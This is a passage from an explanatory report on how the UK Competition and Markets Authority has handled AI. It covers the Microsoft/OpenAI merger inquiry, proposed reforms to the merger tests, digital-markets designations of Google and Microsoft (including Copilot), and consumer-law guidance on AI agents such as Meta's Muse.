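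The conclusion is reasonable on the published evidence. OpenAI had found new investors, arranged other sources of compute and competed with Microsoft for customers. But outsiders cannot check how close the case was, because the CMA redacted most of the evidence on compute and consent. The CMA also acknowledged that there was no "bright line" between the two levels of control, which left it considerable discretion.

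The timing of the CMA's assessment is a bigger problem. The CMA reached its view "particularly in light of recent developments" that had made OpenAI less reliant on Microsoft. It found that Microsoft did not "currently" have de facto control and inferred that no change of control had occurred. This does not quite follow, since Microsoft could have gained control in 2023 and lost it by 2025. The CMA's account of Altman's return makes it unlikely that Microsoft gained control then. However, the CMA did not say what it would have decided under the compute terms that applied for the first 13 months of the inquiry.

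Macfarlanes suggested that the partnership might have changed in response to the inquiry. If so, the CMA influenced the partnership without using its formal powers, but it got no binding commitment that the companies would keep the new terms. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI wanted more compute than Microsoft was providing. The CMA itself linked the changes to OpenAI's demand.

The inquiry took 15 months, almost all of it preliminary work, and never got past the question of jurisdiction. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) shows that the formal case opened on 4 March 2025 and closed the next day. Joel Bamford, the CMA's executive director for mergers, said the CMA was "not blind" to the delay and blamed it on the changing relationship between the companies. That explanation is fair but offers businesses little comfort, because most AI partnerships change quickly.

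### Was the decision political?

The decision came at a bad time for the CMA's reputation for independence. The government had asked regulators for ideas to promote economic growth, and in January 2025 it removed the CMA's chair, Marcus Bokkerink, because it was unhappy with his response. Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon UK, replaced him as interim chair. In February the government told the CMA to prioritise "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions", according to the BBC's *UK competition watchdog drops Microsoft-OpenAI probe*. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, also wanted the CMA to be "more agile" and "less risk averse", according to Jowitt's *CMA Drops Microsoft's OpenAI Probe Amid Government Growth Focus*.

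Rosa Curling, co-executive director of the digital rights group Foxglove, told the BBC that the CMA had delayed the decision for over a year and then dropped the case within weeks of a former Amazon executive becoming chair. She thought large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to "defang" the regulator. Bamford replied in effect that the CMA had to stay within the powers Parliament had given it, and that nobody should read the decision as a "clean bill of health". Microsoft said the partnership promoted competition and innovation, and praised the CMA's "careful and prudent consideration of the commercial realities".

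Foxglove's evidence is mostly the timing. The CMA had already found that it lacked jurisdiction over the Mistral and Anthropic partnerships in 2024, while Bokkerink was still chair, so the OpenAI decision was not a sudden change of direction. A commentator quoted in Computing's *CMA declares Microsoft-OpenAI partnership safe from merger probe* considered the decision relatively straightforward in law but expected it to add to worries about government pressure. Macfarlanes also thought the facts supported the decision, but noted that the CMA might be relieved to avoid a contentious review while the government wanted growth. Political pressure could have mattered without anyone giving an instruction, because the line between influence and control is a matter of judgement, but there is no public evidence that it decided the case.

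### Proposals to narrow the merger tests

The government has since proposed to limit the CMA's discretion by law. According to the law firm Linklaters, *Refining our competition regime*, a consultation published in January 2026, proposed exhaustive lists of what the CMA may consider under the material influence and share of supply tests, to replace the present illustrative ones.

The government would remove a phrase from the share of supply test that allows the CMA to use "some other criterion, of whatever nature", according to the law firm Wiggin. The criteria named in the Enterprise Act, such as value, price, quantity and capacity, would remain. The change could matter for free AI products, which often have no price or sales to measure. In a case like Inflection, the CMA would probably have to argue that visits to a chatbot's website were a measure of quantity.

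Lawyers disagreed about how much the proposals would change. Slaughter and May thought they would do little more than codify current practice. Cleary Gottlieb thought they did not go far enough, and complained that the CMA had stretched the tests to cover deals with minimal connection to the UK. The CMA's *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation* supported "the vast majority" of the package.

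The CMA might still have been able to review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI under a narrower material influence test. If the 2019 investment had fallen below the threshold, the $10 billion deal of 2023 might have been the first to cross it, and the CMA would have had four months to open a case. The proposals, as law firms have described them, do not address growth in influence within a single level of control.

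The government's more controversial proposal is to replace the independent panel members who make phase 2 decisions with committees of the CMA's board. It argues that this would make decisions more consistent and the board more accountable. In a House of Lords debate on 14 May 2026, one speaker warned that the change could increase political influence over cases, according to Parallel Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026). The Entrepreneurs Network's *Compete Overhaul* reported fears that it would also reduce outside expertise and challenge, and proposed giving companies a right to appeal against adverse decisions on their merits. The change would not have affected the OpenAI case, which never reached phase 2.

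The consultation closed on 31 March 2026. *King's Speech 2026* (2026) records that the government included a Competition Reform Bill in its programme for Parliament on 13 May. According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the government had not published its formal response to the consultation by then. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026, so the existing tests still apply.

### How the partnership has changed since

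The partnership changed again less than eight months after the decision. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI (2025) announced that Microsoft's stake was then worth about $135 billion, or roughly 27% of the company. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds. Microsoft (2026) announced that the two companies had loosened their agreement further in April 2026. The main terms changed as follows.

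| | 2023 agreements | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's compute | From Microsoft only | Microsoft has first refusal on new capacity, with waivers mainly for research and training | No right of first refusal; OpenAI agrees to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | Microsoft remains the primary cloud partner |
| Sales through the API | On Azure only | On Azure only | On Azure only until AGI, except for US national security customers | On any cloud; products normally launch first on Azure |
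| Microsoft's licence | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive, with exceptions | Exclusive until AGI; rights to models and products last until 2032 | Non-exclusive, until 2032 |

The April 2026 terms largely remove the contractual basis for the CMA's main concern, because rival clouds can now offer OpenAI's models. The CMA did not order this change. OpenAI had been looking for other partners, and Windows Central reported that Microsoft had considered suing it in March over a $50 billion deal with Amazon. The dispute supports the view that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, although it came a year after the CMA's decision and under looser terms.

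Microsoft and OpenAI still have very large financial ties. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, while Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. Bishop reported in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026) that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox did. Microsoft therefore has a strong interest in OpenAI's success, even where it has less power over OpenAI's decisions.

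The CMA does not appear to have reviewed the partnership again. In June 2026 its case page listed nothing after the publication of the full decision on 15 April 2025. The CMA could open a new case if Microsoft gained de facto control, but changes since the decision have mostly made OpenAI more independent. The CMA has instead turned to Microsoft's own products, with a case under the DMCC Act about its business software.

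## Powers under the 2024 Act and their use on AI products

Since January 2025, the DMCC Act has let the CMA set rules for a very large technology company without waiting for a deal to review. The CMA can therefore act on the concern it raised in April 2024 about companies using established products to steer customers to their own AI.

### Strategic market status

To use these powers, the CMA must designate a company as having strategic market status in a particular digital activity, such as running a search engine. The activity must be linked to the UK, and the company's turnover must exceed £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. This turnover requirement excludes most AI start-ups.

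The company must also have "substantial and entrenched market power" in the activity. To assess this, the CMA has to look at least five years ahead, according to its *Strategic Market Status Investigation into Microsoft’s business software ecosystem* (2026). The CMA must therefore judge whether AI is likely to weaken or strengthen the company's position, which is hard to predict that far ahead.

Finally, the company must have a "position of strategic significance". Any one of four conditions is enough:

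- It is very large in the activity.
- Many other businesses depend on it there.
- It could extend its power into other activities.
- It can strongly influence how other businesses behave.

A company with entrenched power over a product that most offices use will almost always meet at least one of the Act's conditions for strategic significance, so disputes over designation are usually about market power.

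The CMA normally has nine months to decide whether to designate a company, and must first consult on a proposed decision. A designation lasts five years. It does not imply wrongdoing and does not by itself restrict the company's conduct. The CMA can then impose conduct requirements, which Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business* describes as "bespoke legal obligations". For example, these can stop a company from favouring its own products or make it let competitors' software work with them. After another investigation, the CMA can also make a pro-competition intervention to fix a specific harm to competition. This can go as far as ordering the company to sell part of its business. The maximum fine for disobeying is 10% of worldwide turnover. The CMA may accept voluntary commitments instead if they would work faster.

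A designated company must also report some share purchases to the CMA before completing them. The duty applies if the company pays at least £25 million and its stake in a business active in the UK reaches 15%, or passes 25% or 50%. This gives the CMA early warning but no extra power to block the purchase. The duty does not cover AI deals that involve no share purchase, so it would not have applied to Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff.

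The CMA could not act under merger law in the OpenAI case because it could not identify a recent change of control. It does not need one to designate a company under the 2024 Act. However, a designation covers a named activity, not AI models as such, so the CMA can regulate a model only when the model forms part of a designated product or when the company uses that product to favour the model.

### Google search

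The CMA opened its first three investigations in January 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. By October it had designated Google in general search, where Google handled over 90% of UK queries, and both Apple and Google in mobile platforms.

The search designation includes AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates above its results, and AI Mode, which answers questions in a conversation. It leaves out the Gemini assistant, although the CMA said it would keep this under review. People can ask AI Mode and Gemini the same questions, so the distinction may become hard to justify. The CMA could still stop Google from using search to promote Gemini unfairly, but it would have to investigate again before it could regulate Gemini itself.

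Publishers were mainly worried about Google's crawler, the program that copies web pages for its search index. They could not block it without disappearing from Google's search results, and Google used the same copies for AI Overviews. They therefore had little choice but to supply material for summaries that people might read instead of visiting their sites.

In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of Google's AI answers, and out of the training of its AI models outside search, while staying in ordinary search results. Google would also have to credit publishers properly in AI answers. The same package covered fair ranking, users' ability to move their data to other services, and choice screens, which ask people to pick a default search service.

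Google said it was exploring an opt-out for AI features, but warned that new controls should not fragment search or confuse users. It had argued earlier that intervention could slow the launch of new products in Britain. The News Media Association, which represents British newspapers, welcomed the proposals. Cloudflare, an internet company that helps websites manage crawlers, wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI. A publisher could then block the AI crawler and check that the block had worked. With an opt-out, Google still copies the page, and the publisher has to rely on Google to respect its wishes afterwards.

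Even a reliable opt-out may not help every publisher. If one newspaper withdraws a story, Google can often summarise the same news from another. The right to opt out is more useful to publishers whose material nobody else has, and they could use it to bargain for payment.

The CMA imposed three conduct requirements on Google in June 2026, according to the CMA's *Promoting competition and innovation in digital markets*. They appear to be the requirements covering publishers, ranking and data, because the CMA consulted again on user choice in September.

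The September plan would allow AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity onto the choice screens. Google would have to show UK users a screen when they first used an Android phone or opened Chrome, and again every year. *AI rivals not guaranteed spot on Google search screens under UK plans* (Koopman, 2026) reported that assistants would not qualify automatically. The CMA was still consulting on the criteria, which might include technical and security requirements. ChatGPT has become popular without a place on these screens, so the change could matter more to smaller assistants, which may also find strict criteria harder to meet.

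The plan is somewhat inconsistent with the scope of the designation. The CMA thinks people increasingly use assistants as their search service, but it does not treat Google's own assistant, Gemini, as part of search. Excluding Gemini is defensible while it is one of several challengers to traditional search, but would be much less so if it became the main way people searched.

### From cloud services to Microsoft's software

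The Microsoft case grew out of an inquiry into cloud services. Ofcom, the communications regulator, began studying the market in 2022. The CMA followed with a market investigation, a detailed inquiry into whether competition in a whole market is working. In July 2025 the CMA reported that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30% to 40% of UK spending on cloud infrastructure. It also found that Microsoft's licensing terms harmed competition by making some of its software more expensive to run on competitors' clouds than on Azure.

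The inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider strategic market status for Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud services. On 31 March 2026 the CMA's board decided not to prioritise this and announced an investigation into Microsoft's business software. The investigation would let the CMA examine the licensing problem, but it did not cover Amazon. Both companies had offered to change their egress fees, which customers pay to move data out of a cloud, and to make their services work better with others.

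Macfarlanes' *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* called the decision a surprise and said it would prompt questions about whether the CMA was using its new powers enough. Voluntary changes can take effect sooner than formal rules, and they suited a government that wanted regulators to support growth. But the CMA cannot fine a company for breaking a voluntary promise, as it can for breaking a conduct requirement.

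In October the CMA said that Amazon and Microsoft could do more to improve choice, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026). On 19 November it asked cloud developers for evidence about two technologies that can affect how easily they use several providers: software that controls who has access to a system, and Kubernetes, a widely used tool for running applications across many machines.

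The CMA opened the business software investigation on 14 May 2026. It covers five activities, and the CMA published some figures on Microsoft's size in each. The table shows these figures alongside some of the competitors that Microsoft (2026) named in its response of 4 June.

| Activity | Microsoft's main products | Scale in the UK | Competitors, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office software | Word, Excel, Outlook, Teams | 20 to 30 million users in organisations | Google Workspace, Slack, Zoom |
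| PC operating system | Windows 11 | 15 to 25 million users of bundles that include it | macOS, ChromeOS, Linux |
| Server operating system | Windows Server | 30% to 40% of operating system usage on Azure | Linux |
| Databases | SQL Server | $0.5 to $1 billion in revenue from bundles that include it | PostgreSQL, MySQL, Oracle |
| Security | Entra ID, Intune, Defender | 20 to 30 million users in organisations | Okta, CrowdStrike |

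Most of these figures measure how widely organisations use Microsoft's products, not how easily they could switch to others. The CMA commissioned interviews with customers to find out how they choose software and whether they can switch.

The CMA suggested treating the five activities as one "ecosystem", because organisations combine them to create a working environment and Microsoft markets them as a package. Microsoft replied that the activities served different purposes and customers, and that many organisations mixed suppliers. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, similarly objected in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that "business software" was too broad and departed from the CMA's product-by-product approach to search and mobile platforms.

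The objection is most convincing for server operating systems, where Linux is ahead even on Microsoft's own cloud. But a product can help keep customers without dominating its market. If Microsoft's security software works better with Office than a competitor's does, customers have a reason to stay with Microsoft. The case for grouping the products therefore depends less on Microsoft's share of each market than on how well its products work with other companies'.

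### The proposed designation and Copilot

On 16 October 2026 the CMA proposed to designate Microsoft. It found that Microsoft had a "strong position" in all five areas, which came from "the barriers customers face when switching" (Ingham, *Microsoft faces tougher UK oversight under CMA proposal*, 2026). According to *Microsoft’s business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026), these barriers included commercial practices and advantages from integration, which encouraged customers to take more of Microsoft's products and made it harder for other developers to compete.

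Bundling is one of the practices the CMA plans to examine further. A business that already gets Teams as part of a package has little reason to pay for Slack too, even if its staff prefer it. Microsoft pointed out that customers could buy the core Office applications without Teams, and that many used its products alongside those of other companies. It cited figures from the identity software company Okta showing that 48% of Okta's customers used both Microsoft 365 and Google Workspace. But these customers have all bought an independent product that competes with one of Microsoft's, so they are probably more willing than most to mix suppliers.

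The CMA's investigation covers Copilot features inside Microsoft applications such as Word and Excel, and the assistant in the Microsoft 365 Copilot app. The CMA has left open how many of Microsoft's other AI products to include. An anonymous provider of AI services (2026) urged it to cover any AI built into the office suite or Microsoft's cloud, arguing that business customers use these products as a single system.

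The CMA plans to find out whether customers can freely choose the best AI tools, and whether other providers have a "level playing field" against Copilot. An assistant is much more useful at work if it can read a company's emails, documents and calendars and act on them. Microsoft controls the software that holds much of this information. Microsoft could give Copilot better access than other assistants get, or make Copilot the default.

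Microsoft denied that it did this. It said that:

- Copilot was an optional paid extra, which a customer's administrators controlled.
- Customers could connect AI from companies including Google and Anthropic through the same interfaces that Microsoft used.
- It was adding support for the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI systems connect to data and tools.
- ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users and Gemini over 900 million monthly users, so Microsoft's market power could not be "entrenched".

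The point about interfaces matters most, and the CMA can test it. If a competing assistant can reach the same information as Copilot, as quickly and on the same terms, the case for a rule on access is weak. The user numbers are evidence that Microsoft has strong competitors in AI, but they are less relevant because many of those users are consumers. An employee who likes ChatGPT at home may still find that only Copilot can search the company's files. It is also incomplete to describe Copilot as an optional extra, since Microsoft has offered business customers a more limited version, Copilot Chat, at no extra charge.

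Microsoft argues more broadly that AI makes it easier for small teams to build software that competes with established products. This could be right, and the CMA has to take it into account when it looks five years ahead. But AI could also strengthen Microsoft's position if the most useful assistant is the one already inside Word and Outlook.

The consultation closed on 13 November, and the CMA published the responses on 2 December. Google supported designation and cited European action on Windows Server and Teams as precedents for moving quickly, according to EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026). Google has an interest in the outcome because it competes with Microsoft in cloud services, office software and AI. The Open Cloud Coalition, whose members include Google, also supported designation, quoting an estimate by the Social Market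 Foundation, a think tank, that Microsoft's licensing cost the UK public sector about £60 million a year. The CMA has not adopted that figure. Microsoft said the CMA was treating commercial success as evidence of entrenched power.

The CMA must decide whether to designate Microsoft by 13 February 2027, according to its *Proposed decision* (2026). Its plan for further work covers AI features in office software, cloud licensing, interoperability, communication tools and security software. The CMA imposed conduct requirements on Google eight months after designating it in search. If it designates Microsoft in February and moves at the same pace, the first requirements for Microsoft would arrive in about October 2027.

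### Consumer law and AI agents

The Act's consumer powers are quicker to use and reach more companies. Since April 2025 the CMA has been able to decide that a business has broken consumer law, and fine it, without first going to court. The CMA does not have to designate the business or show that the business has market power, so the powers apply to AI companies of any size.

*Direct consumer enforcement* (Cochrane, 2026) reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations by October 2026. In the six months since April, it had imposed over £11.8 million in fines and ordered businesses to pay over £2.3 million in redress. The settlements Cochrane described were about online pricing, not AI.

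One open case concerns AI. In July 2026 the CMA began to investigate how Microsoft told consumers about changes to Microsoft 365 Personal and Family subscriptions, including the addition of Copilot. The investigation complements the case on business software, which covers organisations but not individual customers. The CMA does not have to decide whether adding Copilot harmed competition, because the case is about what Microsoft told consumers.

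The CMA also published guidance in 2026 explaining that existing consumer law applies to AI agents, which carry out tasks for people instead of only answering questions. A business must therefore treat customers fairly and give them accurate information, whether it deals with them through staff or an AI agent.

Meta's launch of Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026 was an early test of this approach. Muse is a personal agent that acts for the consumer who signs up for it. In a statement the same day, the CMA (2026) said that suppliers know far more than their customers about how such products work and can go wrong, so they must explain the risks when people sign up. During use, they must make clear what it means to give the agent more access to information or more freedom to act, and customers must be able to control both easily. The contract must match the marketing and contain no surprises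 about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

Meta had told the CMA about the launch several weeks earlier. After discussions, it made its terms and conditions fairer to consumers before the product reached the public. The CMA did not say which terms had changed, so outsiders cannot judge how much it achieved. An agent can still make mistakes under fair terms, and the CMA advised people to check the agent's permissions regularly and consider starting with limited use.

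Personal agents also raise questions about privacy and payments. The CMA is working on these questions with the data protection, financial and communications regulators, and the four regulators sent ministers a joint letter about such agents on 16 November. The CMA is still talking to Meta and said it would closely review how Muse works in practice.
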